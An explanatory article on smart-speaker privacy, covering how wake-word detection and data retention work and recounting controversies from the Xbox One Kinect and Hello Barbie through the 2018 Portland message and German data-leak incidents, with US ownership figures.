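# Smart-speaker privacy controversies and public acceptance of microphones in the home

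## How a smart speaker listens and what it stores

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant, a program that answers spoken requests. People use it to play music, set timers, switch on lights or check the weather. The best-known models are the Amazon Echo, whose assistant is Alexa; the Google Home and Nest speakers, which run Google Assistant or its replacement, Gemini for Home; and Apple's HomePod, which runs Siri. The Echo reached the general public in the United States in 2015 and the Google Home followed in 2016, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices*, a student project. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), put smart-speaker sales for 2019 at 147 million.

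A smart speaker that answers from across the room must have its microphones on before anyone speaks to it. Most privacy disputes about these products stem from that requirement. Customers, reporters, regulators and courts have argued over accidental recordings, employees who listened to requests, children's data and advertising, and much of the argument depends on engineering details that are easy to confuse.

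### One request, from the room to the server and back

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) traces the request "Alexa, what is the weather in Menlo Park" through the system. Before anyone speaks, the microphones feed sound into a buffer, temporary memory that the device keeps overwriting with newer sound. The buffer holds a few seconds of audio, according to the EDPB. Software on the device checks it for the wake word, the word or phrase (here "Alexa") that makes the device start sending audio to the company. Amazon (2019) told Senator Chris Coons that this software looks for a pattern of sound and does not turn the buffer's contents into text.

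When the pattern matches, a ring of light on the Echo turns blue and the device opens an encrypted connection to Amazon's servers. The audio it sends begins slightly before the wake word. Amazon says this extra audio lasts a fraction of a second, although in published answers to customers in 2014 it said "a few seconds". Google still says that a recording may include a few seconds from before the activation, to catch the whole request. That is long enough to capture a sentence spoken before anyone addressed the device.

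Amazon's servers then check the wake word again, using larger models than the device can run. If this check fails, they stop processing the audio and close the stream. Otherwise, speech-recognition software produces several candidate texts, such as "what is the weather in menlo park" and "watt is the whether in men lo park", each with a confidence score. Language-understanding software classifies the highest-scoring text as a weather request and fills in the place and the day. A program for the task, which Amazon calls a skill and an outside company may have written, receives those details but not the voice recording. The skill returns a forecast as text, which the servers turn into speech and send to the speaker.

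Software in the home starts the recording. While the audio streams, Amazon's servers keep estimating whether the person has finished talking, and they end the recording when the request appears to be over.

After a request, the audio recording remains, along with the transcript the servers made from it. Amazon also stores the text of Alexa's reply and the system's interpretation of the request, which it uses for machine learning.

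### Listening, recording and keeping

In 2018 two US senators asked Amazon whether the Echo was always listening for its wake word. Amazon (2018) replied that the device was "not always listening" but "always available to be engaged". Three years later the EDPB wrote of the same kind of standby, "To be precise, it is constantly listening." The two do not disagree about the engineering, but the EDPB's wording seems more accurate, because software cannot find a word in sound that it does not analyse. Apple has also described its own wake-word detector as "always listening". In what follows, "always listening" means only that the device itself continuously checks sound for its wake word.

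Makers say that a smart speaker on standby saves no audio to lasting storage and sends none to the company. They have products to sell, but there is some outside support for their account. Echo households sued Amazon in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington. In its *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court called it accurate to say that Alexa wakes on a sound pattern matching the wake word. The plaintiffs, who had evidence from inside Amazon, complained of accidental activation, retention and failed deletion, but did not argue that the Echo recorded around the clock.

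What the company keeps, and what it does with it, depends on policy more than on the device, and here the recording and the transcript often follow different rules:

- Amazon told the senators in 2018 that it kept recordings until the customer deleted them. Customers can now also choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, or choose to save no recordings at all. In that last case Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the customer's last exchange in a conversation, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.
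- Google does not save Assistant audio by default. It does save the interactions if the user has left an account setting called Web & App Activity on. For Gemini for Home, Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* gives a default of 18 months for households that use voice recognition and have the history setting on, and Google trains generative AI models on that activity.
- Apple stores no Siri audio unless the user opts in. Under Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, it may keep transcripts for up to two years, filed under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, and may keep the ones its staff have reviewed for longer.

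A customer can therefore hear, truthfully, that a company keeps no recordings of them while it holds a written version of what they said.

### Why the device wakes by mistake

A false wake occurs when a device activates although nobody addressed it. The name "Alex" or someone saying "Alexa" on television might cause one, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Such mistakes are inherent in the detection method, and Apple's engineers explained why in a 2017 article on the phone version of "Hey Siri".

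Their detector takes 16,000 sound samples a second and condenses them into frames of about a hundredth of a second. A small neural network looks at roughly twenty frames at a time and estimates which speech sound it is hearing, out of about twenty possibilities: the pieces of "Hey Siri", silence, and other speech. The detector then has to judge whether the right sounds arrived in the right order, and for this it keeps a running score:

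F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here i is a position in the phrase and t is the current frame. The term q(i, t) is the network's score for how well the current sound fits that position. The two options inside the braces are that the person talking is still on the same sound, with a penalty s, or has just moved on from the previous one, with a penalty m. The detector uses whichever option gives the better total. Siri activates when the score for the final position passes a threshold.

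So the detector only measures how closely a sound resembles "Hey Siri", and Apple has to choose how close a match is enough. If the threshold is high, the device ignores people who mumble or call from the next room (a false reject). A low threshold catches them, but it also lets "seriously" and "cereal" wake the device (a false accept, the engineers' term for a false wake). For any given detector, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. A better detector reduces both, but Apple still has to choose a threshold. Google gives customers part of this choice through a sensitivity setting, which they can lower if the speaker keeps waking by accident or raise if it keeps missing "Hey Google". The setting applies to everyone who uses that speaker.

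Manufacturers reduce the trade-off by checking more than once. In Apple's later design, a permissive detector runs all the time, and a larger, stricter model rechecks whatever it accepts. The location of the stricter check affects privacy. Apple runs it on the device when the hardware is recent enough. Amazon's cloud check happens after the audio has left the house, so it can shorten a mistaken recording but not prevent one.

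According to the Washington court, an Alexa device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, close to once a second, and wakes by mistake in about one in a million of those decisions. That comes to two or three false wakes per device per month, consistent with the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three. The judge observed that a household with a member called Alexa, or one that owns a Lexus, should expect many more. Unlike a phone, which can reject voices other than its owner's, a shared speaker normally has to respond to anyone.

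A clip recorded by mistake may be kept even after the error is detected. Amazon tells customers they can find audio from false wakes in their history, so it stores at least some of it. If the user has activity saving on, Google treats an unintended activation like any other, though saying "Hey Google, that wasn't for you" deletes it from the account's history.

### What each control stops

The speaker's light shows people nearby that audio is going to the company. It also comes on during a false wake, so people can notice the mistake if they are looking at the speaker at that moment. Amazon offers an optional tone for people who aren't looking.

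The mute button is the strongest control. On the Echo, it cuts power to the microphones, and software cannot switch them back on. Amazon says it designed the circuit so that power can reach either the red "off" light or the microphones, never both. Google says muting its speakers stops them from processing even the short snippets of audio they check on standby. A muted speaker no longer responds to its wake word, which is the reason most people bought it. Muting also does not affect recordings the company already has.

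In the voice history, a list in the companion app or on the web, Alexa customers can play back saved recordings and read how the system interpreted them. This is the best evidence an ordinary owner has of what the device picked up, but it is available only afterward and takes some effort to use. In February 2020 the Carnegie Mellon project counted seven steps from a phone's home screen to the Alexa setting that stopped Amazon from saving recordings, six for Google Assistant and five for Siri. It also cited 2019 survey research by Ammari and colleagues, in which 11% of users said they had ever deleted their history.

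When a customer deletes Alexa recordings, Amazon erases the selected recordings and their transcripts, but it may keep records of what Alexa did in response, such as orders, reminders and shopping lists. Outside developers keep whatever their skills collected. Amazon may also keep copies stripped of identifying details, and it keeps the models it has trained on the data. Deletion has not always worked as described. In its 2019 letter, Amazon said that it deleted transcripts from Alexa's main storage systems and was still working to clear them from the others.

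Having to say the wake word is a privacy control, and companies have begun to loosen it. Amazon's Follow-Up Mode lets people continue a conversation without repeating "Alexa". In 2019 customers had to turn it on; now Amazon turns it on when they join Alexa+, the version of the assistant built on a large language model. Google's Gemini speakers also keep the microphone open for a few seconds after a reply, according to Gadget Hacks' *Gemini for Google Home Update*. Local processing, in which the device itself turns speech into text or commands, would let people use a speaker without sending the company any audio, but Amazon withdrew its limited version of that option in 2025.

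### Registrants and bystanders

The registrant is the person who sets up the speaker, links it to an account and accepts the company's terms. Everyone else within range is a bystander, such as a partner, a child, a visiting friend or a plumber. The Washington court stressed that the device does little to distinguish between them, since using an Alexa device requires no sign-in or voice check.

The registrant and the bystander differ in nearly every other respect. The registrant at least had to click past the terms, and also controls the voice history, so they can play back a recording of a bystander who may not know it exists. A bystander can watch the light or press the mute button. On a Google speaker, a bystander can also ask for Guest Mode, which keeps requests out of the owner's account, although the audio still goes to Google.

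The gap matters most with false wakes. Someone who asks Alexa for the weather has at least chosen to talk to it, and the judge thought that choice implied consent to the recording. In a false wake, the device records people who were talking to each other. If one of them never registered the device, it is hard to say when that person agreed to be recorded.

People who say that smart speakers worry them may have any of several things in mind:

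- A false wake could send the company a conversation that nobody meant to leave the room.
- Employees or contractors could listen to recordings, or read transcripts, to check and improve the assistant. This is known as human review, and all three companies do some of it.
- The company could use requests to choose advertisements. Google rules this out for audio recordings but allows it for the text of what people ask.
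- Police could obtain stored data through legal orders.
- An intruder could break into the device or the account, or could just talk to the speaker, since the EDPB found that voice assistants had no access control by default.
- Recordings could sit on a server for as long as nobody remembers to delete them, a practice that the EDPB judged incompatible with EU limits on storing personal data.

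## Early objections to microphones in home products, 2013–2015

People raised most of these worries before smart speakers were common. Between 2013 and 2015, they argued about microphones in a games console, the first Echo, a television and a doll. The evidence comes mostly from campaigners, reporters and individual customers, so it shows what people objected to better than how many objected.

### The Xbox One and its compulsory sensor

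Microsoft unveiled the Xbox One games console in May 2013. It came with a new version of Kinect, a sensor with a camera and microphones that let people control games and television by gesture and voice. The console would not work without Kinect. Harvey Eagle of Microsoft said the sensor had to be connected "in all cases", and Jeff Henshaw, a manager on the project, said owners could switch the camera off but not remove it, as Langley reported in *Xbox One Kinect isn't an Orwellian spy tool*.

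About a week later, Peter Schaar, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, compared the Xbox One to a "monitoring device", according to GameSpot's *Microsoft attempts to calm Xbox One privacy worries*. Microsoft replied that the machine was "not always watching or always listening". But by default, a switched-off Xbox went into a low-power state and kept listening for a voice command.

Microsoft's *Privacy by Design*, published on 6 June 2013, was more careful. It said that the console did not record or upload living-room conversation, that on standby it listened only for "Xbox On", and that owners could turn this off. Data such as facial expressions and heart rate would not leave the console without explicit permission. This was a flawed reassurance, because it presumably told some readers for the first time that a games console might measure their heart rate.

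That same month, the Guardian began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that connected Microsoft and its calling service Skype with PRISM, an NSA surveillance programme. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that Microsoft was then running advertisements with the line "Your privacy is our priority". Some people called Kinect "the future of PRISM", and two members of Congress introduced a "We Are Watching You Act" aimed at Kinect and similar devices. Snowden's documents gave critics a concrete example of what might go wrong, but the objections had started before the documents were published, as Schaar had spoken in May.

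On 12 August 2013, Microsoft dropped its requirement that the Kinect be connected for the Xbox One to work. A reader of the games site IGN had asked whether the console would stop working if the Kinect fell off the television and broke, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft: Xbox One won't require Kinect to function*. Marc Whitten of Microsoft answered that it would keep working. Owners could also turn the sensor off in the settings, and it would then collect nothing, as Romano (2013) reported in *Xbox One won't require Kinect to function*. Whitten's colleague Albert Penello explained on a gaming forum that "there are some scenarios where people just may not be comfortable". Graft (2013), in *No Kinect connection required*, counted this as the latest in a series of reversals, after Microsoft had dropped a daily internet check and a ban on developers publishing their own games.

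Microsoft gave up little in this first retreat, because every Xbox One still came with a Kinect and sold for $500, against $400 for Sony's rival PlayStation 4. It made a larger retreat when *Delivering More Choices for Fans* (2014) announced that people could buy the console without Kinect for $399 from June 2014. In the same post, Microsoft said that more than 80% of owners were actively using Kinect and that the average console received 120 voice commands a month. Microsoft discontinued Kinect in October 2017. Fortune (2019) reported that contractors had listened to recordings of Xbox players, a practice that rarely came up in the arguments of 2013.

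### A television policy and a talking doll

The next dispute began over a sentence in Samsung's privacy policy for its internet-connected televisions, which warned owners that if they said anything personal or sensitive, their words would be among the data "captured and transmitted to a third party" through voice recognition. On 8 February 2015 Parker Higgins, an activist at the EFF, posted the sentence next to a passage from George Orwell's *1984*, and the comparison spread widely, as Mediaite's *Samsung Alarms People with Privacy Policy About Eavesdropping Smart TVs* recounts. The Associated Press's *Eavesdropping concerns in Samsung smart TVs (Update)* (2015) opened by advising readers to watch what they said in the living room.

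*Samsung SmartTVs May Record Conversations* (Holden, 2015) reports a calmer reading from Corynne McSherry, who worked on intellectual property at the EFF, Higgins's own organisation. She said that Samsung seemed to be using an outside service to turn speech into text, and that this was most of what the policy disclosed.

Samsung (2015) gave much the same explanation two days after Higgins's post. A microphone in the television recognised a few fixed commands, such as changing the channel, and did not store or send sound. A second microphone, in the remote control, sent speech to a server for searches, but only after someone pressed a button. Samsung rewrote the policy to describe this and named the outside company, Nuance Communications. Consumer Reports' *In wake of controversy, Samsung changes privacy policy for its smart TVs* (2015) credited the press coverage for the change.

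If Samsung's account is accurate, the original sentence made the television sound worse than it was. The correction told customers more about where their speech went but did not change the practice. Samsung still sent the searches to Nuance, and the new policy allowed Samsung to keep voice commands and their transcripts to improve the feature.

Mattel showed Hello Barbie at a toy fair in early 2015. When a child pressed a button and spoke, the doll sent the recording over the internet to a company called ToyTalk, whose software chose a reply (Snyder, 2015). The doll did not listen continuously, so false wakes were not a concern, but the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, a US advocacy group, still wanted Mattel to cancel it.

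In *Child Advocates Mobilize to Stop Mattel's Eavesdropping "Hello Barbie"* (2015), the campaign objected to a company receiving what children said to the doll. Susan Linn, the group's director, said that children using it "are talking directly to a toy conglomerate". Angela Campbell, a law professor at Georgetown University, noted that in Mattel's demonstration Barbie asked many questions that would get children to talk about their interests and families, information advertisers would value. The campaign also complained that the microphone could pick up other people nearby. Parents would have to give permission, but ToyTalk's policy let the company use recordings for research and to improve its speech recognition.

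ToyTalk said it would never use the data for marketing, and Mattel said the doll met government standards, according to Techlicious. The campaign still launched a public effort called "Hell No Barbie" in November. Its *Advocates Say "Hell No Barbie" to Stop Mattel from Spying on Kids* (2015) objected that ToyTalk employees would listen to children's recordings. This practice, known as human review, became a scandal for smart speakers more than three years later.

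### The Echo goes on sale by invitation

Amazon announced the Echo on 6 November 2014, between the Xbox and Samsung disputes. Customers had to request an invitation to buy it. It cost $199, or $99 for members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service. Newcomb (2014) explained in *How Amazon Echo Can Hear What You're Saying From Across the Room* that the Echo's seven microphones could pick up a command from any direction, even while music was playing.

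Amazon's product page said of the Echo, "It's always on", as quoted by GBH (2014). Constant readiness seems to have been a selling point at the time. Four years later, the company told two senators that the device was "not always listening".

GBH asked readers whether they were ready to bring "an eavesdropping device" into their homes. It also quoted a commenter on the technology site TechCrunch who joked that the US security agencies would like to thank Amazon for "installing spy mics in every home", then added, "love the idea of an always on personal assistant". A reader of MacDailyNews (2014), a site for Apple enthusiasts, found the idea of an always-on listening device at home "positively chilling".

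A second line of criticism concerned shopping. James McQuivey, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told AFP that Amazon had a unique ability to "monetize the microphone" by putting one in the kitchen or the bathroom, where people think of things they need to buy (*Amazon debuts Siri-style virtual assistant in speaker*, 2014). He meant this as praise, or at least as business analysis. A commentary on Robohub, a robotics site, imagined the Echo telling family members apart by their voices and working out that if one liked peanut butter and another liked jelly, the household would want bread. It also said that the Echo captured all audio all the time, which confuses checking sound on the device with recording it. That confusion was common, and Amazon's slogan probably added to it.

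Amazon responded by pointing to the mute button, blue light, optional tone and voice history, all of which it still offers. It warned that the Echo might work less well for owners who deleted their recordings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Internet-connected devices eavesdropping on our conversations?*, from July 2015, also repeated an assurance that the microphone came on only after someone pressed a button or said a word such as "Alexa". This cannot be literally true, because the microphone must already be on to pick up a spoken word.

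By that summer the Echo was on general sale for about $180, and about 90% of its roughly 23,000 Amazon reviews gave it four or five stars. Some owners had noticed the problems but kept it anyway. Steven Combs, a college president in Indiana, saw the blue light come on when nobody had asked the Echo anything, but doubted that anyone would find his household interesting enough to spy on. Michael Edelman, in Michigan, worried about government agencies using such devices for surveillance but left the microphone on. He said people will bring "spying technology into their own house" if they expect it to do something great for them.

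These owners bought an Echo even though they did not trust it. The star ratings are a weaker measure of trust than they seem, because the people most opposed to a microphone at home had mostly not bought an Echo and so did not review it.

### The request for a federal investigation

On 10 July 2015 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit in Washington, asked the US Department of Justice to investigate whether what it called "always on" devices broke the federal law against wiretapping. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate whether companies had told customers enough. According to CIO's *Nest, Amazon and their IoT ilk spark privacy concerns* (2015), EPIC asked in its letter whether the products stored what people said, where they stored it, whether they encrypted it, and whether companies deleted data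 when a device was not in use.

These were good questions, and the answers for Alexa later mattered a great deal, but EPIC's category was too broad. Its list included the Echo, Kinect, two home cameras and Google's Chromium browser, but also Hello Barbie and Samsung's televisions, which their makers said sent speech only after somebody pressed a button. Grouping these products together made it easier for each company to reply that its own device was different. A Samsung spokeswoman, for example, said that EPIC's claims did not match the product.

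Both authorities declined to comment, but the FTC had already published a 71-page report in January 2015 recommending best practices for connected devices. One of its attorneys, Kristen Anderson, told The Christian Science Monitor that companies should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it quickly. Amazon's practice of keeping Alexa recordings until the customer deleted them was hard to reconcile with this advice, which was not binding.

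In December EPIC (2015) still listed its complaint about always-on devices as pending. In a related matter the following March, the FTC warned 12 Android app developers whose software listened for inaudible signals in television commercials. EPIC's *FTC Issues Warning on Cross-Device Tracking and Surveillance Apps* (2016) linked those warnings to two other complaints EPIC had filed. By February 2017 EPIC (2017) was asking Congress to set privacy and security protections for connected devices in general. The Echo remained on the market regardless of anything the two authorities did privately about the 2015 letter.

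### Why Microsoft retreated and the Echo kept selling

Literary Hub remarked that the Echo found plenty of buyers only a year and a half after Snowden's first disclosures. Windows Central argued that people who had played up fears about Kinect later became proud Echo owners. Some surely did, but the Echo could sell well without changing any critic's mind, because people who disliked it didn't have to buy it. Kinect's critics included people who wanted an Xbox but not the microphone that came with it.

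I take this difference between compulsory and optional listening to be the best explanation of the August 2013 retreat.

Penello said as much when he explained that some people would not be comfortable. Sales of the earlier Kinect also support this. It too was a Microsoft product with a camera and microphones, but Xbox 360 owners could choose whether to buy it. Microsoft (2011) reported more than 8 million sales in the first 60 days. Penello's later figures, in Gameranx, were about 26 million Kinects sold and some 76 million consoles, so most owners did not buy one. The comparison is imperfect because the first Kinect came out in 2010, before Snowden's disclosures.

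Price better explains the second retreat, Microsoft's decision to sell the Xbox One without Kinect. Owners could unplug the Kinect from the day the console went on sale, so compulsory listening is a poor explanation for the console's weak sales after that. The Xbox One had sold about 5 million units, several million fewer than the PlayStation 4, and Engadget's *Microsoft lowers Xbox One price to $400 without Kinect* (2014) described the move as a straightforward business decision. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's marketing chief for Xbox, said in GameSpot's *Xbox One boss talks price drop* that the cheaper version was for people who could not yet afford the full package.

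US sales of the Xbox One in June 2014 were more than double those in May, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Xbox One sales double after Kinect cut*. The lower price and the removal of the Kinect sensor took effect on the same day, so their effects can't be separated using this figure. It probably overstates both effects, because Microsoft had announced the cheaper console in mid-May, which gave buyers a reason to wait.

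Kinect's camera must have made it more alarming than the Echo, which had no camera. The EFF described the fear as one of an always-on camera pointing back at the couch. But Samsung and Mattel were criticized over microphones alone, and millions of people had bought the first Kinect with its camera. The camera seems to have added to the objections but not to have determined whether people bought the product.

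Visible benefit is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Microsoft's usage figures suggest that many owners found Kinect useful, but few needed it to play games, and Xbox head Phil Spencer acknowledged that some people just liked to play with a controller. Voice control was the Echo's main feature, so its buyers presumably wanted what the microphones made possible. This fits Edelman's remark about people accepting spying technology in return for something great. However, benefit and choice overlap so much that comparing Kinect with the Echo cannot separate their effects.

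Trust in the brand is the weakest explanation. PRISM hurt Microsoft, and Amazon may have benefited from being known mainly as a shop. But people joked about the NSA on the day the Echo appeared, and they suspected from the start that Amazon wanted to sell them things. Microsoft's name also had not stopped the first Kinect from selling.

The person who bought an Echo chose to have it in the home, but others who lived there might not have. Anjana Agarwal of Issaquah, Washington, brought one home, and after two months her 16-year-old daughter, Aanya Nigam, began to suspect that it was eavesdropping on the living room, though she shared her life freely on social media. Nigam unplugged the device and hid it. Her mother still had not found it when The Christian Science Monitor reported the story.

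## First incidents and fast-growing sales, 2016–2018

Until 2016, objections to microphones in the home were mostly about things that might happen. Then police asked for an Echo owner's recordings, a Google speaker recorded almost everything near it, an Echo sent a couple's conversation to someone they knew, and Amazon gave one customer's recordings to another. Between January 2017 and December 2018, the number of American adults who owned a smart speaker roughly tripled.

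### The Arkansas murder investigation

In November 2015 James Bates had friends over to watch football at his home in Bentonville, Arkansas. He told police he went to bed at 1 a.m. and in the morning found one of the guests, Victor Collins, dead in the hot tub. Police searched the house in December and found an Echo in the kitchen. Prosecutors later charged Bates with first-degree murder.

Police served Amazon with a warrant for the Echo's recordings, transcripts and other text from a 48-hour period around the death. EFF recounted that they seemed to think a device that was always listening might have recorded what went on in the house. The Echo had not malfunctioned, and if it worked as Amazon describes, police could have found little more than what people had asked Alexa in those two days, plus any false wakes.

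Amazon gave police Bates's subscriber details and purchase history but withheld the recordings and transcripts. Police then got a second warrant to search the Echo itself and Bates's two phones. They extracted data from the Echo and one phone, but encryption protected the other. The Echo was unlikely to contain recorded speech, since Amazon says the device never stores audio locally.

In December 2016 the state told Amazon that it would enforce the original warrant, and in February 2017 Amazon asked the court to quash it. Amazon argued that the First Amendment protects both what people ask Alexa and Alexa's replies. It said the replies are protected because they may contain a book or podcast that the person requested, and because they are Amazon's own speech, much like a search engine's results. Amazon argued that police therefore had to show a compelling need for the recordings and a sufficient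 link between them and the crime. EFF, which supported Amazon's position, corrected some early reports that Amazon was claiming constitutional rights for the device itself.

No judge ruled on the argument, because Bates agreed to release the data. The court cancelled a hearing set for 8 March 2017, and Amazon handed over the recordings. The prosecutor, Nathan Smith, said his office got no incriminating evidence from them, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Charges dropped in hot tub death*. That November, Smith asked the judge to dismiss the charges because the evidence could support more than one reasonable explanation. The police department wanted a jury to hear the case. Bates's lawyer, Kathleen Zellner, said the case "fell apart on the medical evidence".

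Courthouse News reported that the Echo had helped build the case against Bates. That seems inconsistent with the dates, because police arrested him in February 2016, about a year before Amazon released any recordings. The investigation made it widely known that Amazon stored what people said to Alexa and that police could ask for it, but it provided no evidence that an Echo keeps a record of everything said near it.

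### A speaker that woke thousands of times a day

Google introduced the Home Mini, a $50 version of its speaker, on 4 October 2017 and gave one to everyone at the launch. Artem Russakovskii of the technology site Android Police put his in the bathroom. Two days later he turned on a nearby television, and the Mini began waking several times a minute, usually to say that it did not understand. In his Google account history he found thousands of recordings, going back to the day he set it up. Zeus News carries his account.

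The cause was a faulty touch panel. Owners could summon the assistant by holding a finger on top of the Mini, but on some units the panel registered presses that nobody had made. Russakovskii could trigger his by knocking on the wall. The wake-word software could not prevent these recordings, because a press activated the assistant without the wake word.

Russakovskii already owned four Google Homes and three Echos. He estimated that together they woke by mistake once or twice every few days, or very roughly twice per device per month. That is in line with the figures the Washington court later gave for Alexa. His Mini did so thousands of times a day. Google told him it had not heard of the problem, although his speaker had been sending it these recordings for two days.

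Google answered Russakovskii's email within ten minutes on a Friday afternoon, collected the speaker that evening and released an update the next day that disabled the long press. It also deleted all activity that long presses had created between 4 and 7 October. On 11 October it permanently removed every touch function from the top of the Mini, including the tap that paused music, as Android Police (2017) reported.

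According to Google, the fault affected only units from its launch events, which presumably included about 4,000 handed out at doughnut-themed pop-ups. But Google could not tell which units would misfire, so it disabled the touch control on all of them, Android Police explained that December. By then, Google had restored the music controls, which users worked by pressing the side of the speaker. MacRumors' *Google Home Mini Update Brings Back Touch Controls* (2017) noted that Google did not bring back touch activation of the assistant.

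Removing the feature was an unusually complete fix for this serious fault. However, Google learned of the fault from a technology journalist who had discovered the Assistant section of his account history only the day before. The Mini had signalled each recording with four small lights, but he wasn't looking at them.

### The Portland recording

In May 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, identified only as Danielle, told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that one of her husband's employees had phoned the couple from Seattle two weeks earlier. The employee told them to unplug their Alexa devices because someone was hacking them. He had received audio files from inside their house. Danielle's husband did not believe it until the employee mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors.

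Nobody had hacked the family's devices. Amazon gave this account of what happened:

1. A word in the conversation sounded enough like "Alexa" to wake the Echo.
2. Alexa interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched something in the conversation to a name in the family's contacts.
4. Alexa asked aloud whether that name was right, and interpreted more conversation as "right".

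Amazon called this an unlikely string of events. It was probably less unlikely than it sounds, because the four errors were not independent. Once Alexa had asked for a name, the software presumably searched whatever it picked up next for one, and then for a yes or a no. A spoken confirmation is a weak safeguard against misheard speech, since the system can mishear the answer too. The servers' second check of the wake word must also have failed. Amazon did not explain when Alexa recorded the message.

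Danielle disputed part of the account, saying that the Echo never told them aloud that it was about to send anything. Amazon's engineer had examined the logs and confirmed the rest of her story, but such logs can show only that Alexa spoke, not that anyone heard it. The family had a device in every room, so the one that spoke may not have been near them.

Danielle said the engineer apologised about 15 times in half an hour. Amazon offered to switch off Alexa's messaging features on her account so she could keep using the devices to control her heating and lights. "I'm never plugging that device in again," she said. She wanted a refund, which Amazon had not agreed to when KIRO 7 reported the story.

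On 11 June two senators, Jeff Flake and Chris Coons, sent Amazon a list of questions. They were concerned that the Echo had "performed precisely how it was designed", according to Giga Law's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident*. That description fits Amazon's own account, in which Alexa followed every step of its procedure for sending a message. Amazon replied in July that it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. Customers were then speaking to Alexa billions of times a month.

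There were probably more such messages than complaints. Danielle found out only because the recipient listened to the file and called, and another recipient might have deleted it or said nothing. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* mentions a man in North Carolina who reported in 2017 that his Echo had sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent. Researchers did not systematically test how often speakers wake by mistake until later. But even if there were several times as many messages as complaints, they would still be rare.

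### A data request in Germany

In August 2018 a man in Germany used his right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask Amazon for the data it held about him. Two months later, Amazon sent him a link to a 100-megabyte file. It contained some of his Amazon searches, about 1,700 voice recordings and a PDF of transcripts. He did not own an Alexa device and did not recognise the voices.

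He told Amazon, which did not reply, although the link soon stopped working. He had already saved the files, and he gave them to the German computer magazine c't because he worried that nobody had told the person in the recordings. The magazine's journalists heard a man in his living room, bedroom and shower, and at times a woman. They identified him from first names, a surname, his questions about the local weather, and public posts on Facebook and Twitter. The man was "audibly shocked" when they reached him, according to Gizmodo's *The Amazon Alexa Eavesdropping Nightmare Came True*, and said that Amazon had not contacted him. Amazon called both men three days after c't asked it about the matter.

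Amazon blamed human error and called the case isolated, but did not answer Gizmodo's question about how the error had happened. The man in the recordings may also have requested his data, and Amazon may have mixed up the two replies. This explanation is plausible but thinly sourced, since it comes from a student newspaper's summary of c't's reporting, OCSA Ledger's *Amazon User Accidentally Receives 1,700 Recordings of Another User's Alexa*.

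*Amazon Sends Alexa Voice Records to Random Customer* (2018), a press release from the magazine c't, described the incident as probably the first reported Alexa data leak. The magazine's reporter, Holger Bleich, said he could not tell whether the case was isolated. A better microphone or wake-word detector would have done less to prevent this incident than any of the others. The files included many ordinary requests for music, alarms and bus or train times, and Amazon had them because it kept recordings indefinitely by default. The man's questions about the weather helped strangers work out who he was, although people often say they have nothing to hide from a device they use for such questions.

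The journalists also identified the woman in the recordings. She had even less control over them, since nothing suggests that she had an account that would have let her delete the recordings of her voice.

### Glitches or warnings

Commentators disagreed about whether these were isolated faults or signs of something wrong with the product. The technology blog The Loop called the Home Mini problem a technical glitch and credited Google for its response. Russakovskii had paid little attention to privacy worries, which seemed "theoretical and unlikely" to him, and he joked about the "tinfoil hat-wearer" who appears whenever a new listening device goes on sale. After his own speaker recorded him for two days, he called it a violation of privacy, but he also praised Google and took home two replacement Minis.

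Other reports on the Home Mini fault were more suspicious. Darrow (2017) wrote in Fortune that technology companies call such fears overblown, "But cases like this make you wonder." Mic's *Google got caught collecting more data than we thought* compared the fault to an earlier scandal in which Google had collected data from people's Wi-Fi networks. The comparison is weak if Google was right that the Home Mini had a hardware defect, because the company gained nothing from thousands of clips recorded in a bathroom.

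After the Portland incident, Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Washington Post that smart speakers were "potential surveillance devices" and that people had brought them into their lives without examining how that could go wrong. Earlier incidents had been easier to laugh at. An Echo had ordered a $170 dollhouse for a six-year-old who asked for one, and a Burger King advertisement had deliberately set off Google Home speakers in viewers' homes. The German case led a columnist in The Washington Times (2018) to ask how many more such human errors Amazon had made, and c't warned that its findings might spoil the fun for families about to unwrap an Alexa device at Christmas.

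"Glitch" describes the Home Mini case well, since a part failed and Google removed the feature that depended on it. The word fits the other cases less well, because in Portland the software followed its normal procedure on bad input, and in Arkansas and Germany the trouble came from recordings that Amazon had chosen to keep. The critics were therefore right that some of the risk came from the design. But they had very few cases, and none involved a company secretly recording people on purpose, the scenario in many early jokes about the NSA.

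### Who counted the owners

The most useful figures on smart-speaker ownership in these years come from surveys of American adults by NPR, the US public radio network, and Edison Research, a polling company. Their *Smart Audio Report Winter 2018* (2018) reports a telephone survey of 1,002 adults in the last week of December 2018. NPR's *One in Six Americans Now Owns a Voice-Activated Smart Speaker* describes a similar survey of 1,010 people a year earlier. NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report* (2018) gives a third estimate, for January 2018, which seems to come from a separate Edison survey called The Infinite Dial.

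| Date | Share of US adults who owned a smart speaker | Number of adults |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | about 7% | about 17 million |
| December 2017 | 16% | about 39 million |
| January 2018 | 18% | about 43 million |
| December 2018 | 21% | about 53 million |

The 7% follows from NPR's statement that ownership rose by 128% during 2017. With about a thousand respondents, a result of 16% could easily be two points too high or too low, so the gap between December 2017 and January 2018 probably does not mean that four million people bought a speaker in a few weeks.

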